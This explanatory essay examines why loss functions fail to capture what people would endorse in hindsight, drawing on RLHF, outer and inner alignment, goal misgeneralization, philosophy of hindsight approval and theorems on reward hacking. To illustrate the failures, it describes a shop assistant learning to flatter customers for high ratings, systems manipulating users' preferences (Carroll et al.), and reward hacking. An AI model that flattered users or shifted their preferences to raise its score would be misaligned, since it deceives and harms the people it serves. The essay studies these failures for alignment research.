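# Why it is hard to specify a loss function that captures what we would endorse in hindsight

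## What would it mean for a loss function to capture what we would endorse?

A loss function is a formula that scores a machine-learning system's behaviour with a single number. Training adjusts the system, in many small steps, to make that number as low as possible. Designers choose the formula, but it usually leaves out what they care about, such as whether a diagnosis helped the patient or whether people still approve of a decision after they have seen and understood its results. A loss function would capture what people endorse in hindsight if the systems that score best on it also produced results that people later approve of. The problem of finding such a function is older than modern machine learning and has been called outer alignment since 2019.

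### How a number becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system learns by trial and error, with a reward to maximize rather than a loss to minimize. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that reads the room temperature and switches a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that maps each temperature to an action. At first the policy is nearly random, and the temperature swings widely. Over many episodes, the actions that brought reward become more probable, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

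In a hypothetical case that is harder to score, an online shop trains an assistant to talk to customers and recommend products. Customers rate each chat from 1 to 5 when it ends, and the shop uses the rating as the reward. The shop wants customers to be glad of their purchase a month later.

Suppose a customer asks for a laptop to edit video, and the policy is equally likely to give either of two replies. The flattering reply calls a cheap laptop perfect for the job, while the candid reply warns that this laptop will struggle with long projects and that a suitable one costs $300 more. The training program samples each reply many times. Customers rate the chat 5 on average after the flattering reply and 3 after the candid one, so the mean is 4. The program then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make the flattering reply more likely, because it scored above the mean, and the candid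 reply less likely, because it scored below. No quantity in this calculation depends on how well the laptop runs. One step might raise the probability of the flattering reply from 50% to 51%, and after a few thousand steps the policy almost never gives the candid reply.

Large systems need more ratings than people can supply, so developers often train a second model to rate replies in their place. Lambert divides this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of replies to the same prompt, record which reply each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, OpenAI used about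 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 in the final stage.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores therefore summarise which of two replies people picked, given what they knew at the time. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", meaning a function that training optimises in place of the one that matters.

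A reward model also makes errors, and a policy that maximises its scores may exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives this as the reason for subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take each thing the new policy might do, work out how many times more likely it has become, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each by how often the new policy does it. For a choice between two replies, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula

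KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here q is the old probability of a reply and p is its new probability. If the probability of the flattering reply rises from 50% to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If it rises from 50% to 60%, the divergence is only 0.02.

Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a number that the developers set. If the reward model scores the flattering reply one point above the candid one, the optimal policy under this objective flatters 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.1. So β controls how strongly training optimises the proxy, but it doesn't measure what the customer needs. A policy's distance from its starting point doesn't determine whether it misleads people or serves them well. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a method for training models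 to reason at length, omits the penalty on the grounds that such a model has to move far from where it began. Its reward comes from a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is no reward model to exploit.

### Objective, proxy, score and verdict

In the shop, "the assistant is doing well" could refer to any of four things.

| | In the shop | When anyone can observe it |
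|---|---|---|
| True objective | Customers buy things they will be glad of | Never directly |
| Proxy objective | The satisfaction rating at the end of a chat, for any chat that could occur | One chat at a time, as soon as it ends |
| Training score | The average rating over the chats that did occur in training, say 4.6 | During training |
| Later verdict | What a particular customer thinks of the purchase a month on | After a month, if the shop asks |

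The training score covers only a sample. An assistant that averages 4.6 with people who buy laptops may get poor ratings from people who buy car seats, and nobody could tell this from the 4.6. The flattering reply creates a different gap, between the proxy and the true objective. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in an experiment reported in *RLHS*. When they trained chatbots in a simulated marketplace, satisfaction ratings rose while the buyers' true utility fell.

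A customer's later verdict on her laptop is better evidence of the true objective than her earlier rating, but it is not quite the true objective either. She may be content with the laptop because she never learns that a better one cost the same, or angry with it because a courier dropped the box. The verdict also arrives a month after the rating has been used in training.

Numerical closeness to the true reward is a poor guide to whether a proxy is good enough. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to waiting. The best policy keeps repeating this cycle. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a small positive reward of M/20 because it leads to the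 goal. If M is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, this proxy is exactly right in two states and off by 2 points in the third, on a scale that runs to 20. But repeating the cycle earns 21 points of proxy reward every 102 steps, or about 0.2 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 at every step, and no policy can do worse.

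A loss function is therefore best judged by what a policy does when it achieves the best possible score. The usual reward function for chess passes this test. As Van Roy notes, a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures exactly what a player wants. He thinks an accurate reward function may be impossible to specify in more complex settings.

### From Wiener's warning to outer alignment

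In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) raised concerns about machines that learn. He reported that checkers programs that learned from earlier games could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine built to conduct a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because it can't learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

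Wiener was writing about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to step in before it is complete. With such machines, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put in is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The factory owner would have disapproved of the bottles from the start if he had seen the warehouse, but his judgement, though sound, came too late to be of use.

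*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms outer alignment and inner alignment. Training might produce a model that itself searches among options and ranks them by its own criterion, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. If it does, alignment can fail in two places. Outer alignment means matching the loss function to the goal the programmers intended, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-optimizer's criterion to the loss function. A shop that rewards its assistant for end-of-chat satisfaction when it wants lasting satisfaction has an outer alignment problem, whatever happens inside the assistant.

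### A correct objective can still produce a wrong goal

To illustrate the inner gap, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze. The reward function is right throughout, but every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for red things scores just as well as one that heads for doors. The difference appears only in a new maze, where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

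*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates failures of this kind in working systems, and its definition doesn't require the model to perform search internally. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model trained with correct feedback remains competent in a new setting but behaves as though it were pursuing a different goal. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe its own past reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was a loss of capability, and it reduced reward less, since an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1.

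The distinction matters in practice because the fixes differ. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. More varied experience solved the problem without any change to the reward.

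More varied chats would only teach the shop's assistant more reliably what earns a 5. If the shop instead trained it on the verdict given a month later, at a time when every product review in the catalogue was honest, the assistant might learn to recommend whatever has the best reviews, and keep doing so after sellers begin to buy fake ones. The objective would then be right but the learned goal wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both faults.

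### Disputes over the definition

Researchers disagree about how exact the distinction between outer and inner failures is. *Outer Alignment*, a reference entry by markovial, Pace and Dakara on the discussion site Alignment Forum, warns that even experienced researchers often can't tell them apart, and calls the categories fuzzy. For example, the transcript of a chatbot flattering its users looks the same under either kind of failure. The reward model might overrate flattery, or the policy might have picked up the habit even though the reward model rates flattery correctly, because flattering replies in training also happened to be helpful.

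The terms also vary in scope. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, defines inner alignment broadly as whether a system robustly pursues the objective it has, then gives the mesa-optimizer version as the more formal definition. The formal definition applies only to models that contain a mesa-optimizer, and many may not, whereas the broad one applies to every trained system.

A definition in terms of the best-scoring policy still has to specify which inputs count towards the score. If only the training data count, a lookup table of the right outputs gets a perfect score, but few people would call it aligned. If every possible input counts, the loss must have a sensible value in situations its designers never considered, and it may not. A system might also exploit a security hole to overwrite its own score. One can count that as a flaw in the loss function, on the view that every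 way of hacking a loss is part of its specification, or as a flaw in the software around it.

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) offers a tighter definition, which judges the finished system. A loss function achieves what the paper calls external alignment if it produces a model that, together with a decision rule, maximises the human's expected utility. In pneumonia diagnosis, for example, a loss that rewards accurate probabilities doesn't account for how bad it is to miss a case. But if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor can use the model's probabilities to make the right decisions by treating whenever the probability exceeds 10%. The loss therefore meets the definition even though it doesn't resemble the doctor's values at all, which gives some support to the claim that a loss function never had to capture them. The definition is this easy to apply because someone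 has already supplied the utilities, whereas the shop has no such figure for being glad of a laptop.

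## Is approval in hindsight a clear and reliable standard?

The shop could try to get such a figure by phoning every customer a month after the sale, but it would still have to decide what to count. Besides customers who are content only because of what they never learn, there may be some whom the assistant has talked into wanting less. Approval in hindsight could mean any of three things:

- Actual approval is what the people concerned do approve of when someone asks them later.
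- Informed approval is what they would approve of if they kept their values but knew every relevant fact, including where the alternatives led, and made no errors of reasoning.
- Reflective approval is what they would approve of after an ideal process of reflection, which may change their values as well as their beliefs.

Informed approval is close to what Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls informed preferences, or what a person would want if she were rational and informed. The shop can record actual approval with a phone call, but nobody can observe informed or reflective approval, so anyone who wants to train on either has to predict it.

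Four cases show how the three differ. In the hidden harm case, a laptop copies its owner's private files to a stranger, and she never finds out. In the lucky gamble case, from *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015), a parent bets a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The changed taste case comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. In the disagreement case, a planning system closes a street to cars, and a year later half the residents are delighted and half are furious.

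| | Actual approval | Informed approval | Reflective approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm | Yes | No | Almost certainly no |
| Lucky gamble | Yes to the money, perhaps no to the decision | Yes, if the facts include the winning spin | Yes, if the facts include the winning spin |
| Changed taste | Yes | Possibly still yes | Depends on whether reflection starts from the old Alice or the new one |
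| Disagreement | Split | Less split, if the quarrel is partly about facts | Split, unless reflection brings people together |

The case of the hidden harm gives the simplest reason not to use actual approval as the standard, because a system that maximises actual approval gains as much from concealing a harm as from preventing one. The other cases are harder because more information wouldn't clearly resolve them.

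### How knowing the result distorts judgement

Howard uses the college fund example to distinguish accepting a result from endorsing the decision that led to it. The child can be happy with the money and still think the parent was wrong to gamble it. People find it hard to keep these two judgements apart.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing a result affects people's estimates of how likely it was. In one, participants read a short account of the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Fischhoff told one group no ending and told each of four other groups that a different ending had occurred. The average probability of a British victory was 34% in the group told no ending and 57% in the group told that the British had won. For a peace settlement, the least expected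 ending, the figures were 12% and 27%. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have foreseen.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found a related bias in five studies published in 1988. In one case, a doctor decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. The doctor has the same information in the version where the patient lives and the one where he dies. Participants understood that the outcome shouldn't count, but they still rated the decision as better when the patient lived.

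When we judge a decision in hindsight, we are partly judging luck. Requiring the judge to know all the facts doesn't remove this problem. If a parent plays a slot machine and wins, a judge who knows about the win has to conclude that playing was the best thing the parent could have done that night. To condemn the gamble, the judge has to ignore the result and consider only what the parent could have known beforehand, which means judging by foresight rather than hindsight.

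The problem is smaller than it looks for a loss function, because training averages over many cases. Suppose the gamble turns $10,000 into $40,000 one time in five and loses everything otherwise. A policy of gambling then turns $10,000 into $8,000 on average, and four children in five have a grievance. The families' verdicts would show that the policy is bad, as long as they weren't collected only from the winners. Averaging works less well for rare disasters. If a gamble brings a small gain 999 times in 1,000 and ruins the family the other time, a sample of 500 verdicts has about a 61% chance of including no ruined family.

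### Being glad of the wrong choice

Even a judge without these biases can be glad of a choice that was wrong, as Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. She starts with an evening on which she could work on a paper or go to a film. If she works, she'll be glad tomorrow that she did, so she should work. That looks like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old girl could use the same form of reasoning to conclude that she should conceive a baby now, because she'd love the child and be glad she had it, and that looks like bad reasoning.

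Both arguments seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. According to the principle, she should prefer it now. Harman's case against it has four premises:

1. A girl who has decided to conceive at fourteen can predict that she will later prefer to have done so.
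2. Her later preference will be reasonable, because it comes from love for a child who by then exists.
3. She will be no worse informed than she is now, and no worse at judging.
4. She should nevertheless prefer to wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

If all four are true, the principle is false. The girl's preference changes because she comes to love her child, not because she discovers that early motherhood was best. Her love makes the new preference reasonable without showing that the earlier one was mistaken. Harman makes the same argument about parents who decline a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and later love the deaf adult as he is. That example is more contentious because it assumes that the parents should have chosen the implant, and Howard rejects the assumption that deafness is worse than hearing. The argument doesn't depend on that example, though, since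 one counterexample is enough to refute the principle.

Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad one did something is usually good evidence that one should do it. In her example, working on the paper is the better option, which is both why she should do it and why she'll be glad she did. The evidence fails when the gladness would be unreasonable, would rest on misleading information, or would come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

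Measuring how glad people are doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, yet she would be more intensely glad to have had that child than to have decided against it. A system that maximised the strength of later gladness would steer her towards having the child, even though she ought to reject that choice.

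Howard replies that Harman's exceptions rule out too much. Piano lessons also change who a child becomes, and parents can reasonably defend them by saying the child will be grateful one day. Howard thinks the mistake is to consider how glad someone will be after only one of the options. If the girl waits until her twenties, she'll be just as glad of the child she has then, so expecting to be glad of an early birth gives her no reason to prefer it.

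Howard tests approval in hindsight with the case of an old French circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The injury closed off most of the other lives the boy might have led, so his approval may just be a way of coping with what remained. Howard wants the father to consider the boy's likely attitudes in every relevant future, including those where his legs are intact.

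Comparing options in hindsight improves on asking about only one, but it requires information that a training signal usually lacks. A customer can report on the laptop she bought, but she can't report on the one she would have bought after a more candid reply. The comparison may also produce no winner, as with the mother of four, who would be glad either way. This is less of a problem for Howard than it would be for a designer, because she is asking which ways of treating a child are permissible, whereas a loss function has to rank the options.

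### Experiences that change the judge

Informed approval assumes that a person could know every relevant fact while keeping her values. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, gives a reason to doubt this. Her subject is the choice whether to have a child, when people make it by imagining what parenthood would be like for them:

1. To choose rationally on this basis, a person has to estimate how good each possible future would be for her, weight it by its probability, and pick the option with the highest total.
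2. Some experiences are so new that nobody can know what they are like without having them. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves.
3. Having a first child is normally an experience of this kind, and for many people it also replaces some of their core preferences.
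4. A childless person therefore can't estimate how good parenthood would be for her.

Paul argues that choosing on this basis is therefore not rational, whether the person decides to have a child or not. She doesn't claim that every choice to have a child is irrational, since people can have other reasons.

Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, argues that choices in which a later experience transforms the chooser pose no difficulty for standard approaches to rational choice. One way to defend that view is to treat the unknown experience like any other uncertainty. A woman might give parenthood a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −5. Its expected value is then 5.5, which she can compare with a value of 4, for example, for remaining childless. She can do this without knowing what parenthood feels like, by basing the numbers on what parents tell her. Howard similarly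 recommends the testimony of people who have been through an experience. Reports from many people give her some evidence of how she will respond, though they don't settle it.

The reply deals better with missing knowledge than with changing preferences. Suppose parenthood would turn someone who loves travel into someone who loves staying at home. A quiet evening would then have different values for her present and future selves, and testimony can't determine which value to use in the calculation. Waiting until she judges the choice in hindsight doesn't settle it either, because by then she knows what one of the two lives is like, and living it has changed how she judges both.

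### Asking an ideal adviser

Reflective approval would rely on the judgment of an improved version of the person. The philosopher Peter Railton set out the best-known theory of this kind in 1986. He argued that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. Railton's example is a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of him who knew this would want him to want clear fluids instead.

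The improved self acts as an adviser because what he wants for himself would be a poor guide for the actual person. Someone who knows every road doesn't need a map, for example, but he would want a version of himself who was lost to have one. The adviser can easily judge the case of the hidden harm because he knows about the copied files. The case of the changed taste is much harder, because he has to fairly weigh a life of careful eating against a life of contented fast food.

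David Sobel argued in 1994 that an adviser may be unable to compare lives, because he must know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. An adviser who remembers city life can't experience her life as she does. He could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but he would have to bring the memories together at the end, and it isn't clear that he could then compare the lives accurately.

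Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that an adviser who had absorbed all this experience might have a very different character from the original person. The adviser's wishes would then have no obvious authority for that person. How people respond to facts also depends on the personality they already have, so there may be no neutral personality from which to assess every possible life.

These objections are strongest when the adviser has to know everything. An adviser who knows only what is relevant to the choice could give sound advice about milk or laptops without becoming very different from the person being advised. The theory is therefore more useful for choices that leave a person much the same than for cases where a system might change who she is.

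### When people disagree

Better information would also narrow some disputes between people. Residents who oppose the street closure because they expect worse air pollution might change their minds if measurements showed cleaner air. But others simply value easy parking more than quiet. Gabriel points out that someone can be fully informed and rational in Hume's sense and still have any aim, including harming themselves or others. He adds that people who grew up with few opportunities may want little because they learned to expect little, and correcting their factual beliefs might not lead them to hope for more.

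In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a standard that applies reflective approval to everyone at once. A powerful AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted or where the prediction was too uncertain. The AI's designers would not have to write down a list of values, and the standard leaves room for moral change.

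The residents may not agree even after reflection, though. If they would still disagree however long they thought about it, a system that holds back leaves the street open to cars, which half of them oppose. If the system acts anyway, it needs a rule for combining their wishes, and no such rule meets every reasonable requirement. The designers also have to decide how much agreement is enough and whose wishes to include. Gabriel prefers to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair. A fair procedure might lead the losing side to accept the closed street, even if they are never glad of it.

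Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine a more radical doubt, that natural selection may have shaped human values because they helped people to reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Reflection that starts from such values could make them more consistent without making them more correct. On the most ambitious version of the argument, we know of no way to get from our present values to the correct ones. Dale and Saad stress that arguments of this kind are extremely controversial. The ambitious version is also less worrying for someone who thinks the correct values are simply whatever people would endorse on reflection, because on that view there is no separate moral truth to miss.

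### When the system can change what people want

In the examples so far, luck, love or experience changed the judge's preferences. A trained system can also change them because doing so improves its score. To study this, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a single fixed reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The same event can receive different scores depending on the person's θ when she judges it.

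In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The Bob who has never seen them rates each showing at −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each showing at +100. Suppose the system shows them three times, and doing nothing would be worth 0. There are at least three ways to add up the total:

- If the initial Bob judges every step, it is −100 − 100 − 100 = −300.
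- If Bob judges each step as he is at that moment, it is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.
- If the final Bob judges every step, it is 100 + 100 + 100 = +300.

The final Bob's total corresponds to actual approval in hindsight and gives the strongest incentive to convert him. Even a single showing scores +100. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to this objective, because people compare a model's replies after reading them. A model trained this way can gain by flattering its judges, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

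When Bob judges each step as it happens, conversion lowers the total reward by 100 once and raises it by 100 at every later step, so it breaks even at two showings and comes out ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible reward functions who can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, changing the person becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable fix, because clickbait brings reward immediately and loses trust later, which gives a short-sighted system more reason to use it.

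Letting the initial self judge everything also has faults, though it looks safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system keeps him one, and converts him back if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he will dislike the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, even though he rates every step at −10.

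They compare eight objectives in all, and each has a cost:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make later selves miserable |
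| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their natural development unchanged | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Still permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
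| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition as a form of privileged reward. Their own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if every possible self expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. It allows a tutor to change a pupil if the pupil would welcome the change both before and after it. The initial Bob objects to every showing, so in his case only inaction passes.

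The examples are deliberately tiny. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that it will fail often. In them, the designer already knows every reward function and how it changes. With real people, a designer would also have to estimate these.

Even with perfect estimates, designers would still have to choose an objective. The numbers in Bob's case could be exactly the same for a child who hates piano practice at first and later loves it, yet most people would call the piano practice education and the conspiracy theories manipulation. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right objective, so designers have to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic that acceptable trade-offs exist, because people usually manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences should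 count.

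## Why can the objective not be written out in full?

Even if the designers agree on whose approval counts and when, they still have to turn that agreement into a formula. Some of the obstacles are practical and come from limited time and foresight, while others are matters of principle that more drafting would not remove.

### Conditions that nobody thinks to state

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that uses a small time machine to make chosen outcomes happen. The user sets how likely time is to reset after each outcome, so the outcomes that tend to occur are those with a low chance of a reset. A man in a wheelchair uses the pump to try to save his mother from a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so he selects her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas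 main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

He could add a condition against explosions, but she might then fall from a window. Arranged as a series of patches, Yudkowsky's examples look like this:

| Condition added to the wish | Outcome that it leaves open |
|---|---|
| She gets far from the centre of the building | An explosion throws her body out |
| The building doesn't explode | She falls from a window and breaks her neck |
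| She survives | She comes out with terrible burns |
| She is unhurt | A monster carries her out and leaves her traumatised |
| She is calm | She ends up on a desert island, away from everyone she knows |

Further questions remain, such as whether the family dog may die in the rescue, or a convicted murderer.

The pump also has a crude version of approval in hindsight, an Emergency Regret Button. It treats any future in which the user presses the button as extremely bad. When the man reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him. The function penalised pressing the button, so an outcome in which he regrets the result but can't press it scores well.

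Yudkowsky argues that a person rejects a plan to blow up a building with his mother inside because he foresees that she would die and wants her to live, not because he has a rule against it. Each patch to the wish records his verdict on one path but not the values behind it, so the wish grows into a lookup table of verdicts on every possible future. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

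Yudkowsky accepts that a complete description of a person's judgements would be finite, so the obstacle is practical, though perhaps enormous. Its size also depends on what the system can do. The pump can bring about almost anything that physics allows, whereas a thermostat can only switch a heater on or off, and its designer can check both actions. In a note added in 2024, he says his argument is about how much information a system's goals must contain. He did not mean that an advanced AI would be unable to predict human values.

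### Contracts have gaps too

Employers have a similar problem when they write contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to what economists call a complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such contracts are usually impossible to write. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

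Most of the reasons for these gaps also apply to reward functions. People can't think of every contingency, and thinking through even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. A designer can't use a reward that no known technique can implement, just as a court can't enforce a term that depends on something it can't verify. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

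Adding every measurable term to a contract may even make it worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a 1991 analysis by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a school considers paying teachers according to test scores. Teachers would then spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may produce better teaching, even though it ignores the test scores. Similarly, the online shop might get worse advice by adding a reward for fast replies, even if it values speed.

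People can work under incomplete contracts because other institutions fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. It learns a route in an empty room, and later a vase of water appears on that route. Nothing in the reward depends on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract didn't mention the vase either would walk around it. She knows the contract has implied terms, and that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke the vase. She might also feel guilty. Nothing similar fills the gaps in a loss function unless the designers build it.

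Designers can't simply add a community's norms to the objective, because norms depend on context. Suppose a vase stands in the path of a robot carrying boxes. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need. But the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing all this down is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They propose building systems that predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and penalize those actions.

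Predicting a community's norms would cover many more cases than a list of prohibitions. However, the prediction would become part of the objective, so its errors would matter. A worker who misreads a norm can ask a lawyer, and a court can correct her afterwards. If a system does something no community has yet considered, there may be no settled norm to predict.

### When a narrow task stands in for broad values

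Perhaps designers don't need a complete objective if they can write a smaller one that never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate when this is possible. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π is expected to earn under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

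J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders, so raising the expected reward under one can never lower it under the other. Ties don't count as opposite orders. Two functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, and a function is trivial if it gives every policy the same score.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable across the eight possible choices of rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises the proxy score from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1. The designer can leave things out as long as their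 combined value is no more than that of any single thing included.

That result assumes the robot never acts at random. To see why this matters, suppose the shop's assistant has three possible responses to a customer:

| Response | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the right laptop | 10 | 1 |
| Pass the customer to a human colleague | 5 | 0 |
| Recommend the wrong laptop | 0 | 0 |

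If the assistant must always give the same response, the proxy is unhackable. It gives a handover the same reward as bad advice, but it doesn't reverse any true ranking. Suppose instead that the assistant can guess, and that it names the right laptop one time in ten. Guessing has an expected proxy reward of 0.1 and a true value of 1, while always handing over has a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 5. Switching from handovers to guesses therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true value. To prevent every such reversal, the proxy reward for a handover has to be exactly halfway between the rewards for good and bad advice, for example 0.5 if those are 1 and 0. But that proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true function does, so it no longer simplifies anything.

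Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Among all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so policies with equal reward lie on parallel planes. If the planes of two reward functions tilt differently, any region with some volume contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. This remains true if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that act almost predictably, because those sets also have volume.

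In a finite set of policies, by contrast, every reward function is unhackable with at least one other reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies in the set differ in how often they take some action in some state. The set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is one example. But a language model normally samples its words at random, so its policies belong to the stochastic case.

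Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task can't be a safe stand-in for broad human values. A reward for washing dishes isn't constant, and it ranks some policies differently than a person's full values would, so the pair is hackable by the theorem. A reward function must then either encode the broad values, which may be intractable, or risk exploitation. They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

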